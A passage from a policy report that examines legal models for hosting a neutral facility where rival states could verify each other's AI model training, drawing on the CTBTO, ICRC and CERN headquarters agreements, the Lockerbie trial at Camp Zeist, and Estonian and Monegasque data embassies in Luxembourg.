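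- Austria must help representatives and experts to enter the country, and may not expel them for their official work. These duties hold whether or not Austria has diplomatic relations with the state concerned.

The Commission's power to make rules is unusually strong. If Austria passed a law requiring data centres to keep logs for the police, the Commission could forbid such logs on its premises and follow its own rule until the dispute was settled. Under the arbitration clause, if either side fails to appoint its arbitrator within six months of the other's appointment, the president of the International Court of Justice can do so.

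The promise on equipment would help A and B recover their chips at the end, but it lifts only Austria's restrictions. American export controls would still apply to American chips, so the US government would have to license using them in the facility and perhaps moving them later to another country.

### Do "archives" include model weights?

Most of these agreements date from when archives were on paper, and none mentions model weights. In the running example, a courier brings A's encrypted snapshot to the facility on a hard drive. The computer decrypts the snapshot, holds the weights in memory while it repeats part of the training, and then deletes them. Lawyers could dispute whether a file that is readable for a few hours is an archive, or even a document. No court appears to have ruled on this.

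The answer may matter little while the weights are in the building, because the police could not enter to read the memory without consent. It matters more when an outside contractor holds the files or a court orders somebody to hand them over.

The best wording on protection comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which helps victims of war. The ICRC is a private association under Swiss law, but the Geneva Conventions give it official functions. A Swiss consultation report on the website Demokratis therefore classes it as an "international institution", one of the categories eligible for full privileges. Sensitive work alone would not make a company hired by A and B eligible.

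The ICRC's *Agreement between the International Committee of the Red Cross* (1993) already protected "data media" that the committee owned or held. The committee is immune from lawsuits, with several exceptions, including traffic accidents and disputes with staff. Buildings and assets that it uses are immune from execution even if somebody else owns them. This would help in the "trusted cluster" of Baker and colleagues, where B supplies the chips. If B kept ownership, a clause that covered only the organisation's own property might let B's creditors seize the chips.

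The Swiss Federal Council's *Protocole modifiant l'Accord* (2020) updated the Red Cross agreement to extend inviolability to data that others entrust to the committee for its humanitarian work, in physical or digital form, whoever holds, hosts or processes them on its behalf. If a hosting agreement copied this clause and replaced the humanitarian mandate with a verification mandate, the word "processes" would make it hard to argue that model weights lost their protection when they moved from a disk into memory. Naming weights, training data and encryption keys in the clause would remove any remaining doubt.

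The protocol also exempts staff from testifying about what they learned at work, even after they leave. A similar rule would be useful for the human assessors whom Harack and colleagues imagine inside the facility.

| Agreement | Files protected | Machines protected from seizure | How the host can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations, 1946 | Documents the UN owns or holds in Switzerland | The UN's own property | Three months' notice, if talks on changes fail |
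| CERN and Switzerland, 1955 | Documents CERN owns or holds | CERN's own property, wherever it is | Two years' notice, if talks on changes fail |
| ICRC, 1993, as amended in 2020 | Data in any form, including data that others entrust to it | Anything it owns or uses | Two years' notice |
| CTBTO Preparatory Commission, 1997 | The Commission's own archives, records and documents | Property at its seat, and its own property elsewhere | Austria cannot end it alone |

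The Vienna text would be the hardest for a host country to abandon, but its protection of archives may not cover files that still belong to A. A and B would do best to combine the Vienna termination clause with the Red Cross wording on data.

### The intrusion at the Red Cross

The 2020 changes would better protect the committee's documents and communications "in an increasingly digital world", according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Switzerland and ICRC sign protocol amending headquarters agreement* (2020). The changes took effect on 1 January 2021. That November, hackers broke into servers holding the committee's data at a contractor's site in Switzerland.

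The committee discovered the intrusion on 18 January 2022, 70 days after it began. The attackers had reached personal data on more than 515,000 people, including detainees, missing people and the families of the missing. They got in through a known software flaw that the committee had not yet patched, and used code written specifically for its servers. The committee did not publicly name a culprit.

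The data were inviolable throughout, since the new clause expressly covered information held by a contractor. But the agreement binds only Switzerland, and nothing suggests Switzerland broke it. A foreign intelligence service that wanted A's weights would not be a party to the hosting agreement either, and it could attack from abroad without encountering Swiss or Austrian police.

An air gap would have blocked the route these attackers used, because they needed to reach the servers over a network. It would not stop malicious code hidden in an update that a courier carried in. The facility would also be slow to install urgent security fixes if A and B each had to inspect them first, and in the Red Cross case the attackers got in because a fix was installed late.

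## What did the Lockerbie trial at Camp Zeist establish?

A and B would have to agree on members, a director and a budget to found an international organisation, and they might fail to. A host can instead sign a treaty that lets another state's institution work on its territory for a single job. The Netherlands signed such a treaty with Britain in 1998, and a Scottish criminal court, with its own prison, then sat at Camp Zeist, a former American airbase near Utrecht.

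### How a Scottish court came to sit in the Netherlands

On 21 December 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over the Scottish town of Lockerbie, killing 270 people. In November 1991, Scottish prosecutors obtained a warrant for two Libyans, Abdelbaset al-Megrahi and Al-Amin Khalifa Fhimah, and the United States indicted them. Grant (1999), in *Scots law under the microscope*, describes the deadlock that followed. Britain and the United States insisted on a trial in one of their own countries. Libya replied that its law barred it from extraditing its citizens, and that a 1971 convention on crimes against aircraft entitled it to refer them to its own prosecutors. *Trial of Lockerbie Suspects before a Scottish Court in the Netherlands* (1998), a legal commentary, reports that Britain and the United States also refused to give Libya the evidence it needed to hold a trial there.

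Each side offered a court that the other rejected, much as A and B would each reject a verification centre on the other's soil. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Libya in 1992 and added to them in 1993. Libya softened its position over time, and Plachta records that it offered to admit British and American observers to a Libyan trial, or to let the International Court of Justice decide which country had jurisdiction.

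In January 1994, Robert Black, a law professor at Edinburgh, and Ibrahim Legwell, who led the suspects' defence, agreed on a plan for a trial in a neutral country under Scots law, with a Scottish judge presiding over an international panel. Britain and the United States did not accept a neutral venue until August 1998, and their plan used only Scottish judges. Libya then spent nearly eight months seeking assurances about the two men's safety in the Netherlands and about where they would serve any sentence. After Nelson Mandela and the Saudi ambassador to Washington intervened, the men surrendered in the Netherlands on 5 April 1999.

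### What the Dutch promised

The Dutch and British governments signed the 29-article *Agreement concerning a Scottish trial in the Netherlands* (Tractatenblad, 1998) on 18 September 1998. The Dutch government's *Memorie van toelichting*, a memorandum to parliament, called the arrangement at Camp Zeist a temporary "spatial immunity". Dutch law stayed valid inside the camp, but Dutch officials could not enforce it there without the court's permission.

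Article 5 made the premises inviolable. Dutch officials needed the consent of the Registrar, the court's chief administrator, to enter on duty. In an emergency, they could presume consent only if they could not reach the Registrar or a deputy in time. The Vienna agreement for the test ban organisation is looser, because Austria may presume consent whenever there is a fire or a threat to life. A building full of secret files would be safer under the Dutch rule, because emergency services would in effect have to try to contact its administrator before entering.

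The court's property was immune from search, seizure and confiscation, whoever held it, and Article 8 added immunity from every form of legal process. The court could waive its immunity from legal process and let a contractor sue, but no waiver could allow its property to be seized.

Article 9 protected the court's archives and "all documents and materials made available, belonging to or used by it", but only inside the Netherlands. This wording would suit A and B particularly well because it would cover a snapshot that still belonged to A, and "materials" could more easily be read to include weights in a chip's memory than "documents" could. Article 11 gave the court's couriers and sealed bags the same status as diplomatic ones.

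Under Article 6, Dutch law applied in the camp unless the treaty provided otherwise. But the court could make regulations for its premises, and Dutch laws that conflicted with them did not apply there. If the Dutch disputed a regulation, it remained in force until the two sides settled the dispute. Austria accepted the same rule in Vienna, but arbitrators can eventually decide disputes there. Article 28 of the Lockerbie treaty provided only for "consultation and negotiation" between the two governments, so a disputed regulation could have stood until Britain gave way or the court closed.

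In other disputes, the lack of an arbitrator would have favoured the host. If Dutch police had forced their way in, Britain could have protested, but the treaty gave it no outside judge to appeal to. Article 26 also let the Netherlands take any measures that it "may consider necessary" for its national security, which left the Dutch to decide what was necessary. This exception overrode every other article, including the one on inviolability. Switzerland's agreement with CERN has a security exception too, but Switzerland must contact the laboratory when it uses that exception. The Dutch had no such duty, and a host with the same freedom could halt a check on A's model without having to justify its decision to anyone.

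The treaty also needed a supporting Dutch statute. Until the handover, the two Libyans could challenge their detention and extradition in Dutch courts. Afterwards, the government wanted Dutch judges to reject any such challenge, because it feared unresolvable conflicts of jurisdiction. It borrowed the wording from the law that had brought the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal to The Hague. A company could similarly ask a local judge to stop a check at a computing facility if the check involved its trade secrets, so the host might need a statute requiring its judges to decline such cases.

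### Power, money and time

The Dutch guarded the outside of the camp and sent police inside only at the Registrar's request. The Registrar had to give them the name of everyone entitled to carry a gun there, and the type and serial number of each weapon. A site with guards from two rival states would need a similar list.

Under Article 12, the Dutch had to secure electricity, water and telephone services for the court on fair terms. Where they supplied a service or controlled its price, the rate could not exceed the lowest comparable rate for essential government agencies. If supplies failed, the court had the same priority as those agencies. These terms matter more to a computing facility than to a court, because a power failure would interrupt any check it was running.

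Britain bore all the costs, including those of the Dutch. Before each quarter it deposited the sum that the Dutch justice ministry expected to spend. Unofficial estimates put the trial at £30 million to £50 million, according to Grant. Aust, then a legal counsellor at the British Foreign Office, notes in *Lockerbie* (2000) that the United States agreed to pay a substantial part. Payment in advance kept the host from having to cover the costs itself, and would do the same for the host of a neutral facility. But if A and B each paid half, either could leave the facility short of money by missing a deposit, so they might want to pay several years' costs into a fund at the start.

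The treaty's initial term was one year. Under Dutch law, a treaty that short did not need parliament's approval, although the government asked for it anyway, partly to cover a possible extension. The year began on 8 January 1999, but the trial was not due to open until May 2000. On 16 December 1999, the two governments exchanged notes extending the treaty "for as long as necessary", as Tractatenblad's *Verdrag inzake de rechtszitting van een Schots hof in Nederland* (1999) records. If the Dutch had refused, the court would have lost its legal basis about three weeks later, while it was still holding two prisoners. A and B would be unwise to let a host refuse an extension while A's files were on the machines.

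After the extension, neither government had a right to end the treaty alone. It would expire the day after the trial ended, except for the provisions needed to close the court in an orderly way.

### What Security Council Resolution 1192 added

Libya and the United States did not sign the treaty but were bound instead by Resolution 1192, which the Security Council adopted on 27 August 1998, three weeks before the signing. The Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it impose duties on every member state.

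The Security Council resolution required all states to cooperate with the trial. Libya had to ensure that the two men appeared and supply any evidence or witnesses in Libya that the court requested. The Netherlands had to detain the men when they landed. Britain also relied on the resolution in domestic law. Grant explains that the order allowing a Scottish court to sit abroad was made under a 1946 act for carrying out the Council's demands.

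The resolution also gave Libya a reason to comply. Sanctions would be suspended as soon as the Secretary-General reported that the men had arrived and that Libya had satisfied French investigators about the bombing of another airliner. According to Aust, the suspension took effect from 5 April 1999, the day the men landed. It did not depend on the verdict, so Libya did not have to wait for one. A and B could similarly tie a benefit, such as relief from a trade restriction, to A's delivery of its files. Both sides could see whether A had delivered them, and A would have less to fear from a mistaken result.

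The Security Council would be less useful if the rivals were the United States and China, because each can veto its resolutions. If both wanted a facility, the Council could oblige other countries to let couriers through and to respect the site. But if either rival cheated or walked out, the Council could not punish that country as it had punished Libya.

### The verdict and the dispute over its fairness

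Three Scottish judges, sitting without a jury, began hearing the case in May 2000. On 31 January 2001, they convicted Megrahi of murder and acquitted Fhimah, who went home to Libya. Megrahi received life imprisonment with a minimum of 20 years. The judges were unanimous, but *The Lockerbie Trial Verdict* (Scharf, 2001) interprets their judgment as a sign that the case was close. Five judges sitting at Camp Zeist refused Megrahi's appeal on 14 March 2002.

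Megrahi's conviction was still disputed long after the court closed. In 2007, Scotland's commission for reviewing convictions found six grounds for a possible miscarriage of justice, as JURIST's *UN Lockerbie trial observer urges probe of UK-US Pan Am 103 investigation* (2007) reported. Megrahi abandoned the resulting appeal in 2009. The commission referred the case again in 2020, after his death, and five different judges upheld the conviction in January 2021.

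The trial's best-known critic is Hans Köchler, an Austrian philosopher of law and one of the international observers nominated by the Secretary-General under Resolution 1192. In his February 2001 report, *Unfair Trial*, he praised the court's staff and the conditions in its prison but concluded that the trial as a whole "was not fair". He objected that two prosecutors from the US Department of Justice had sat beside the Scottish prosecution throughout, passing documents, though no official list of the court's officers included them. He also objected to the presence of a former senior Libyan official on the defence side.

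The handling of evidence was another problem. The prosecution dismissed a set of CIA cables about one of its main witnesses as irrelevant. The defence got some of them released, and Köchler judged them highly relevant. He also said that documents held by an unnamed foreign government never reached the court. The verdicts seemed inconsistent to him because the charges described the two men as acting together, and he suspected that politics had influenced the outcome.

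Scottish prosecutors answered that Köchler had misunderstood a system in which the two sides, not the judges, investigate the case and choose the evidence. A UN spokesman called his report a personal opinion and said that an observer's job was only to watch. *Lockerbie trial damned by UN report* (Paul, 2001) includes both replies. On the Americans' presence in court, Scotland's chief prosecutor replied that he could decide whom to invite to join him, according to Scotland on Sunday. After Köchler criticised the appeal as well, a British minister told parliament that the trial had "met the highest standards of fairness" (Hansard, 2002).

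Köchler's case is strongest on who was in the courtroom and what the court did not see. The chief prosecutor defended the Americans' presence rather than denying it. Köchler's suspicion about the verdict is weaker, because he inferred political influence without direct proof. The two verdicts could also be consistent, because the Judiciary of Scotland's *Megrahi decision summary* (2021) lists evidence specific to Megrahi: a shopkeeper said he resembled the man who had bought the clothes packed around the bomb, and he was at the airport in Malta on a false passport when the bomb began its journey.

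The 2021 judges also considered documents that the prosecution had failed to disclose, mostly about the shopkeeper's reliability, and found that they would not have changed the result. This would probably not have reassured a Libyan who distrusted Scottish justice, since Scottish judges had again reviewed a Scottish trial. The European Court of Human Rights, outside that system, had rejected Megrahi's claim without asking Britain to respond. Lord Lester, one of the lawyers who brought the claim, still believed that Megrahi had suffered a serious miscarriage of justice.

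Köchler replied to the UN spokesman in *Statement by Dr. Hans Koechler* (2001) that the Council had never defined what an observer was to do, so he had decided for himself that the job included judging the trial's fairness and telling the public. If A and B invited observers from other countries to a neutral facility, they would need to settle beforehand what the observers could see and whether they could publish. Otherwise, the side that lost a check could publicize a critical observer's views, and the other side could say that the observer had no business commenting.

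### How far the comparison goes

The court at Camp Zeist sat in a neutral country, but one side ran it. It had Scottish judges and procedure, and Britain paid for it. The British ambassador in The Hague decided whether to waive the immunity of its judges and officials. Prosecutors had full diplomatic immunity, while defence lawyers had narrower protection for their papers and work. The equivalent for AI would be a laboratory that one country owned and staffed in a third country, and to which its rival had to send files. Libya accepted a similar arrangement after years of sanctions, but neither the United States nor China is likely to. The Iran–United States tribunal is a much closer precedent for joint control by two rivals.

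The treaty did reflect Libya's interests. Under Article 16, Britain could not move the two men to its own territory except to serve a sentence or, if they agreed in writing, for a jury trial. But Libya was not a party to the treaty, so it had no right to invoke it if Britain broke this rule. The United States was not a party either, and Klip (1999) warned in *Lockerbie Trial in the Netherlands* that the outcome would not bind it. For a neutral facility, A could ask for a rule like Article 16 that its files never go to B's territory. A, B and the host should all sign the treaty, so that each can hold the other two to it.

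The Dutch appear to have kept their agreement. Köchler, who criticised much else about the trial, did not accuse them of interfering. But the Netherlands was hosting an ally's court with the Security Council's support, and the main groups of African, Arab, Islamic and non-aligned states had endorsed the idea of a neutral venue. Nobody with much power over the Dutch wanted them to stop the trial. So their conduct is good evidence that a host will keep its promises when that is easy, but weak evidence of what it would do under pressure from Washington or Beijing.

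The trial also differed from a neutral facility in being public. During the appeal, the BBC broadcast the proceedings live online in English and Arabic, according to the Scottish Courts and Tribunals Service's *Lockerbie trial*, so outsiders could judge the reasoning. With a neutral facility, outsiders would see only a result, and A and B's confidence in it would have to come from inspecting the machines and the program beforehand.

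The Lockerbie court was temporary and had a single task. The treaty named the two accused, so it could not have covered a third Libyan, Abu Agila Mohammad Mas'ud Kheir Al-Marimi, whom American prosecutors accuse of making the bomb. A judge in Washington hopes to begin jury selection for his trial on 19 January 2027 (ABC News' *US judge eyes January trial date for Libyan man* (2026)). A standing facility would have to handle models built after the parties signed its treaty, so the treaty would need to define a type of check instead of listing cases.

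The Netherlands has used much the same arrangement since Lockerbie, although Britain and the United States called their plan "an exceptional measure". In 2016, it signed a treaty with Kosovo to host a special court that Kosovo was setting up, as another Dutch explanatory memorandum (*Memorie van toelichting*) explains. A foreign state's institution can therefore work on Dutch soil without the special circumstances of Lockerbie.

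A and B could begin with a job as narrow as the Scottish court's, such as a single check of the one run A has declared. Even repeating the whole run would take 1,000 chips 174 days, which would fit within a one-year treaty. The year should start when the machines are ready, because the Lockerbie treaty's first year ended before the trial began.

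## What legal status do data embassies have?

A data embassy is a set of servers that hold one state's data in another state under a grant of immunity. Estonia, for example, rents space in Luxembourg for servers that hold copies of vital government records. Luxembourg treats the servers as Estonian state property, and its police and courts must leave them alone. This is a simpler promise than the one the Dutch made at Camp Zeist. A and B could try to protect a neutral facility in the same way, without founding an international organisation.

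Estonia wanted the arrangement because its government depends heavily on digital records. In 2007, cyberattacks knocked out Estonian banks, newspapers and government websites, as Internet Policy Review's *Data embassies* recounts. With copies of its registers abroad, the government could restore them after a worse attack and, in theory, keep working from exile.

### Why diplomatic law was not enough

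The Vienna Convention of 1961 already provides most of the protection a state would want for its servers. It keeps the host's officials out of an embassy and makes the embassy's property immune from search, requisition (the government taking it for public use), attachment (a court freezing it to secure a claim) and execution. The embassy's archives are inviolable wherever they are. Its staff may send messages in code, and nobody may open its diplomatic bags. The host must protect the building, property and archives even if the two countries break off relations or go to war.

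But the Convention gives these protections to a diplomatic mission, the people who represent one state in another. The protected premises are the buildings the mission uses for its work, such as negotiating and reporting home, so a rented room of servers with no diplomats in it doesn't clearly qualify. Similarly, the archives rule covers the mission's own papers, but a land register belongs to a ministry at home. Partners at the law firm Baker Botts, writing for Bloomberg Law, warn that it would be risky for a state to rely only on the diplomatic treaties to protect a data embassy.

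In the preamble to their agreement of 20 June 2017, Estonia and Luxembourg wrote that the agreement was "in the spirit of" the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, but that the Convention was "not sufficient to set a legal framework" for hosting data. The Luxembourg parliament's file on the agreement, Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi 7185* (2017), includes the text and a government memorandum. According to the memorandum, the data centre is not an embassy in law or diplomacy, and the Convention does not apply to it.

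The immunity therefore comes entirely from a treaty that binds only two countries. Nearly every state is a party to the Vienna Convention, but a third country that broke into Estonia's servers would not breach the 2017 agreement. Mando Rachovitsa, a legal scholar at the University of Nottingham, looks for third countries' duties in diplomatic law, the law of war and the principle of sovereignty, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Rachovitsa on the Data Embassy Model* (2026). Rachovitsa describes the centre as having diplomatic status under a special treaty regime, which goes further than the Luxembourg government's own account. A and B could avoid some of this uncertainty by asking the countries their couriers pass through to sign a short, separate agreement.

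State A could instead put the computers inside its real embassy in the host's capital, where the Convention would more plausibly apply. B's inspectors would then need A's permission to enter, which A could refuse at any time.

### What general law says about state property

A state's property abroad has some protection even without a special treaty. Under customary international law, a court normally may not seize a foreign state's property to enforce a judgment unless the state has consented, has set the property aside to pay the claim, or uses it for commercial purposes. A 2004 UN convention on state immunity, which few states have ratified, follows the same approach and lists property that courts should not treat as commercial, including military property and state archives that are not for sale.

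In *Jurisdictional Immunities of the State* (2012), the International Court of Justice applied the customary rule of state immunity to a building that was not an embassy. Greek claimants had won damages against Germany for a wartime massacre and obtained a legal charge over Villa Vigoni, a German state-owned cultural centre in Italy. The Court held that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by allowing the charge, because Germany used the villa for non-commercial government purposes.

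By this reasoning, chips that A's government owned and used only to check a treaty should be safe from the unpaid builder's claim in the earlier example. But the rule deals with courts enforcing claims and gives no clear protection against a police search or a government taking the chips for itself. It would also do little to protect a company's property. American frontier models belong to private developers, so if A were the United States, the weights in the building might not be state property.

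### The agreement of 20 June 2017

The Estonia–Luxembourg agreement fills several of these gaps in ten articles. Luxembourg rents Estonia a dedicated space in working order, and Estonia brings its own equipment. The Luxembourg parliament approved the agreement on 14 November 2017 by 58 votes to 2.

Article 3 makes the premises inviolable and exempts them from search, requisition, attachment and execution. No Luxembourg official, whether administrative, judicial, military or police, may enter without the approval of Estonia's authorised representative. Luxembourg may presume approval in a fire or other dangerous emergency that needs immediate action. Austria has a similar rule for the test ban organisation.

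Luxembourg must also guard the space to the same standard as its own. A parliamentary committee took this to mean meeting NATO's standards for physical security. The committee thought an online attack fairly unlikely because the centre would not be connected to the internet. Harack and colleagues consider the same air gap for a neutral facility.

Article 5 gives the equipment and software licences that Estonia installs immunity "from every form of legal process". A Luxembourg court could not order their seizure, whether or not Estonia used them commercially.

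Under Article 6, everything Estonia stores in the space counts as Estonian state archives, which are inviolable. Estonia may use any code or encryption and send material by diplomatic courier, and Luxembourg may not censor or restrict its communications. The article also names data storage devices, though its examples, such as magnetic tapes and diskettes, were already outdated in 2017.

The archives clause would help with the problem of company property because it depends on who stores the data, not who owns them. If A's government placed a developer's weights in the room, a clause with the same wording would make them A's archives under the treaty. The definition of equipment is narrower, covering assets that Estonia owns and uses "for the storage of data and information systems". It might exclude chips that A rented, or chips that repeated part of a training run instead of storing anything.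 The agreement also protects "information systems", which suggests that Estonia may run software there, but A and B would want their agreement to include the word "computation".

Article 7 of the agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg forbids any use of the premises that is incompatible with the agreement's purpose or with international law. But Luxembourg has no right to enter and inspect the premises, so it would have to rely on outside information. If it suspected Estonia was misusing them, it could ask for arbitration or end the agreement.

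Under Article 8, each country appoints one arbitrator, and those two choose a third, who must not be a citizen of either country. If the appointments are incomplete after three months, either country can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to make them. If the president is Estonian or from Luxembourg, another member of the Court makes them instead. A similar clause in a treaty signed by A, B and the host would prevent an American or Chinese president of the Court from choosing an arbitrator in a dispute about American and Chinese files.

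Either country can end the agreement with 24 months' notice under Article 10. After that, Luxembourg may hand the archives and equipment only to Estonia's authorised representative. If it cannot identify one, it must protect them as it would its own archives until a legal representative of Estonia appears. This rule would be useful if a foreign army occupied Estonia and set up a rival government.

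Estonia's agreement with Luxembourg gives no immunity to people. Luxembourg's police could arrest an Estonian technician outside the server room and ask what was on the servers. Estonia can accept this because Luxembourg is an ally and the room needs few staff. A neutral facility, however, would have guards, operators and perhaps human assessors who had seen A's secrets.

### Monaco's version

Monaco signed a similar agreement with Luxembourg on 15 July 2021, and the Luxembourg parliament approved it on 9 November 2022, according to DLA Piper's *New Monaco data embassy in Luxembourg* (2022). Monaco wanted a site at least 150 kilometres from its territory, so that a natural disaster at home would be unlikely to reach the site. The text is in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi 7957* (2022).

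Luxembourg's agreement with Monaco improves on the Estonian text in several ways. It uses the term "immunity from execution" and applies it to the data as well as the machines. It bars officials of other countries, as well as Luxembourg's, from entering without Monaco's consent. Luxembourg also may not obstruct entry by Monaco's own people. This last promise would matter to B, because the host could otherwise lock out its inspectors.

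The Monaco agreement also normally requires Luxembourg to give six months' notice before transferring the premises or changing who manages them. The building belongs to Luxconnect, a company majority-owned by Luxembourg. A foreign intelligence service could exploit a change of owner or manager, so A and B might ask for the right to veto such changes instead of just receiving notice.

One of its provisions lets Monaco's judicial authorities enter the space, so a Monegasque judge could in principle order a search there. This provision would not suit a shared facility, because if A's judges had the same right in a building that also held B's secret test questions, B would have to trust A's courts.

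### Bahrain's law and the Saudi draft

Luxembourg negotiates a treaty with each guest country. Bahrain instead passed a general law, *Legislative Decree No. 56 of 2018*, for foreign customers of its cloud computing companies. A customer's data are subject to the law of its home country and the exclusive jurisdiction of that country's courts and authorities. If a court in that country issues a final order to disclose or preserve the data, Bahrain's judges and Attorney General must enforce it on request. The cloud company must send the Attorney General a copy of any such order it receives.

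Bahrain's law covers private companies as well as governments, so it could protect a developer's weights without turning them into state archives. But it does not make premises or machines inviolable. Bahraini creditors could try to seize the chips, and nothing in the law would stop the police from entering. The law leaves room for a treaty to add more protection.

Bahrain's law applies only to countries and data centres that its cabinet has designated. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026), written with the consultancy Bain & Company, gives Switzerland as an example of a country whose own law can apply in these data centres, but it is unclear which countries the cabinet has formally designated. The cabinet can also remove a country, and Bahrain's law then continues to apply to it for only 120 days, which is too short for 1,000 chips to repeat all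 of A's declared run.

The Bahraini law would have a more basic problem with a shared check. A customer's protected content includes the results of its computing. If A supplies the weights, B supplies the test, and the result is "fail", both could claim that result as their content. A's court could order the operator to keep it secret while B's court ordered its release, and each court would have exclusive jurisdiction. The law has no rule for resolving this conflict, because it provides for only one customer per set of data.

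Saudi Arabia has proposed a more elaborate scheme. Its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law on 14 April 2025 (Clyde & Co, *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction*, 2025) and took comments until 14 May (DGA Group, *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law*, 2025). The law would create three kinds of hub. A private hub would be reserved for one foreign state and governed by that state's law. In an extended hub, an operator or its users could run work under a foreign state's law. A virtual hub would be a shared data centre where foreign work stayed under a foreign state's legal authority.

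The private hub in the Saudi law comes closest to Estonia's arrangement, but it also has only one guest. Customers can share a virtual hub, but they want to be kept apart, whereas A and B need their files brought together in one computer. Internet Policy Review still described the law as a draft in August 2026, and Saudi Arabia does not appear to have adopted it since.

### The plans of India and the Emirates

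India has considered both placing a data embassy abroad and hosting one. Internet Policy Review reports that India was exploring one in the United Arab Emirates, and that Singapore had considered placing one in GIFT City, a financial centre in the Indian state of Gujarat. In October 2026, a short Russian news report, Infox.ru's *Россия и Индия могут реализовать проект «посольства данных»*, said that Russia and India were studying a project to store and exchange sensitive government data. None of these plans appears to have produced a signed treaty, so they offer no clauses to copy.

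| Scheme | Legal basis | What the host protects | Status by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia in Luxembourg | Treaty of 2017 | Premises, machines, data and communications | Approved; the most mature example |
| Monaco in Luxembourg | Treaty of 2021 | Much the same, with wider limits on entry | Approved in 2022 |
| Foreign customers in Bahrain | General law of 2018 | Home-country jurisdiction over data | In force, but only for designated countries |
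| AI hubs in Saudi Arabia | Draft law of 2025 | Foreign law in three kinds of hub | Apparently still a draft |
| India in the UAE | None known | Unknown | Under study |
| Singapore in India | None known | Unknown | Under study |

Formal data embassies are still rare. The research company Gartner predicts that at least 15% of nations in volatile regions will have signed agreements for one by 2029 (Davison, 2026, *Boom in data embassies predicted as nations combat 'digital bullseye' risk*). Interest has grown since March 2026, when drone strikes on Amazon data centres in the Gulf disrupted airports and a stock market. A host's promise not to enter a building offers no protection against such strikes, which is a limit of every scheme in the table.

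### From backup storage to AI computing

Estonia originally created its data embassy to keep spare copies of its records. A neutral AI facility would mostly run computations and would store little data for long. The World Economic Forum's paper, published in May 2026, describes a similar shift from storage to computing in data embassies. It uses the term "digital embassies" and includes arrangements that give a country access to AI computing abroad because it lacks the land, energy or money to build enough at home.

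The Forum's framework lists five matters for governments to settle: political commitment, the legal agreement, data handling, technical safeguards and day-to-day operation. Some of its advice would suit A and B well. It recommends confidential computing for sensitive work, encryption whose keys no intermediary holds, and regular review of access logs by an independent body such as a joint commission. It also suggests protecting guests if demand for computing surges in the host country, so that a government short of capacity does not quietly give them lower priority.

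The framework is non-binding advice. It compares two legal routes that existing schemes have used, a treaty like Luxembourg's and a general law like Bahrain's. The Forum considers the treaty strong on inviolability and the law quicker to put into effect. Speed would matter if A and B wanted a check within months. But the host could later amend its own law without the consent it would need from A and B to change a treaty.

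The Tony Blair Institute's *Digital Embassies and AI Sovereignty* (2026) is more cautious about computing abroad. It divides the field into four tiers: backing up data, running systems from abroad, keeping public services going during a crisis, and using foreign computing for work that a country could not do at home. Only the first is well established. The Institute warns that legal guarantees from the host country may not help with the fourth tier if the threat is an embargo, an export control or the company that runs the machines.

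This warning applies to a neutral facility, which could need an American export licence for its chips whatever the host had promised. Estonia's centre also drew on outside companies. Microsoft helped test the idea, and Dell EMC, Ericsson and Telia supported the country's government cloud, according to Internet Policy Review. Dependence on suppliers mostly threatens a backup's reliability, but if rivals use the machines to settle a dispute, each would also worry that a supplier from the other's country had tampered with them.

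### Two owners in one room

Proponents of data embassies assume that the guest and the host are on good terms. The Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg* describes the purpose as keeping data safe in "another, friendly, country". The World Economic Forum suggests starting with trusted political allies, and the Tony Blair Institute expects the first arrangements within groups such as NATO and the EU. Estonia and Luxembourg belong to both, and their agreement draws on EU law. A building that met NATO's security standards would do little to reassure China.

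This need not rule out the model, because A and B could each trust the host without trusting each other. A country on decent terms with both could sign a data embassy treaty with either. The greater difficulty is that such a treaty protects one owner from everyone else, so a treaty with A would protect A from B.

If the host copied the 2017 agreement with A in Estonia's place, A's representative would decide who could enter. A could keep B's inspectors out, and the host's police would have to help if A asked. Because the premises would be inviolable, A could tamper with the machines as easily as it could at home. Stronger legal protection for A would therefore give B less reason to trust the result.

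If the host gave B the rights Estonia has, A would again have to fear theft. B could copy a snapshot onto a hard drive and send it home in a sealed diplomatic bag, which neither the host nor A could open. The right to send encrypted messages without restriction would be just as dangerous, because A could not tell whether B was sending a maintenance report or part of the model.

Naming A and B as joint guests would solve only part of this. The host's officials would need consent from both before entering, as Harack and colleagues' idea of joint control requires. But each guest would also need rights against the other: to enter, to inspect the machines, to search bags that leave the room, and to block any message it had not approved. The 2017 agreement contains nothing like this, because Estonia had no co-owner to guard against. Inside the machine room, tight restrictions would have to replace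 the agreement's freedom of communication. A and B could still keep ordinary diplomatic privileges in offices elsewhere on the site.

Other clauses also assume a single owner. The arbitrators settle disputes between Estonia and its host, but B's main complaint would be against A. When the agreement ends, everything goes back to Estonia, whereas A and B would have to divide machines they had paid for together and decide who kept the logs. This would be simpler if a joint body owned the machines, as an international organisation in Geneva would, but A and B would then have to found one.

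A data embassy might work better as a storeroom next to the neutral facility. Baker and colleagues' test for abrupt jumps in the weights takes little compute, but it needs every snapshot of a training run. A could keep these snapshots encrypted in its own room in the host country, under a treaty like Estonia's, and release them to the checking room once both sides had agreed on a test. B would not need to enter the storeroom, because it could use the commitments it held to confirm that each file was the original. A could still empty the room at any time, but a missing file would be obvious as soon as the facility requested it.

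## Could the host state, or a power pressing it, stop the facility?

The host's police could enter the building whatever the hosting agreement promises. Harack and colleagues concede that a host "retains the ability to seize that location by force", and they think every verification scheme has to plan for this, however unlikely it is. A host could also limit which equipment and people reach the site, or monitor the signals that leave it.

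Yet they argue in a note that hosting a neutral data centre would give a country little diplomatic or military power, apart from the secrets inside. They add that if several countries each had a facility, no single host could win concessions by threatening a shutdown. A host might well be able to stop a check but gain little from it. The note gives no examples, but states have in several cases acted against foreign institutions on their territory or put pressure on institutions hosted elsewhere.

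### The raid on Mexico's embassy

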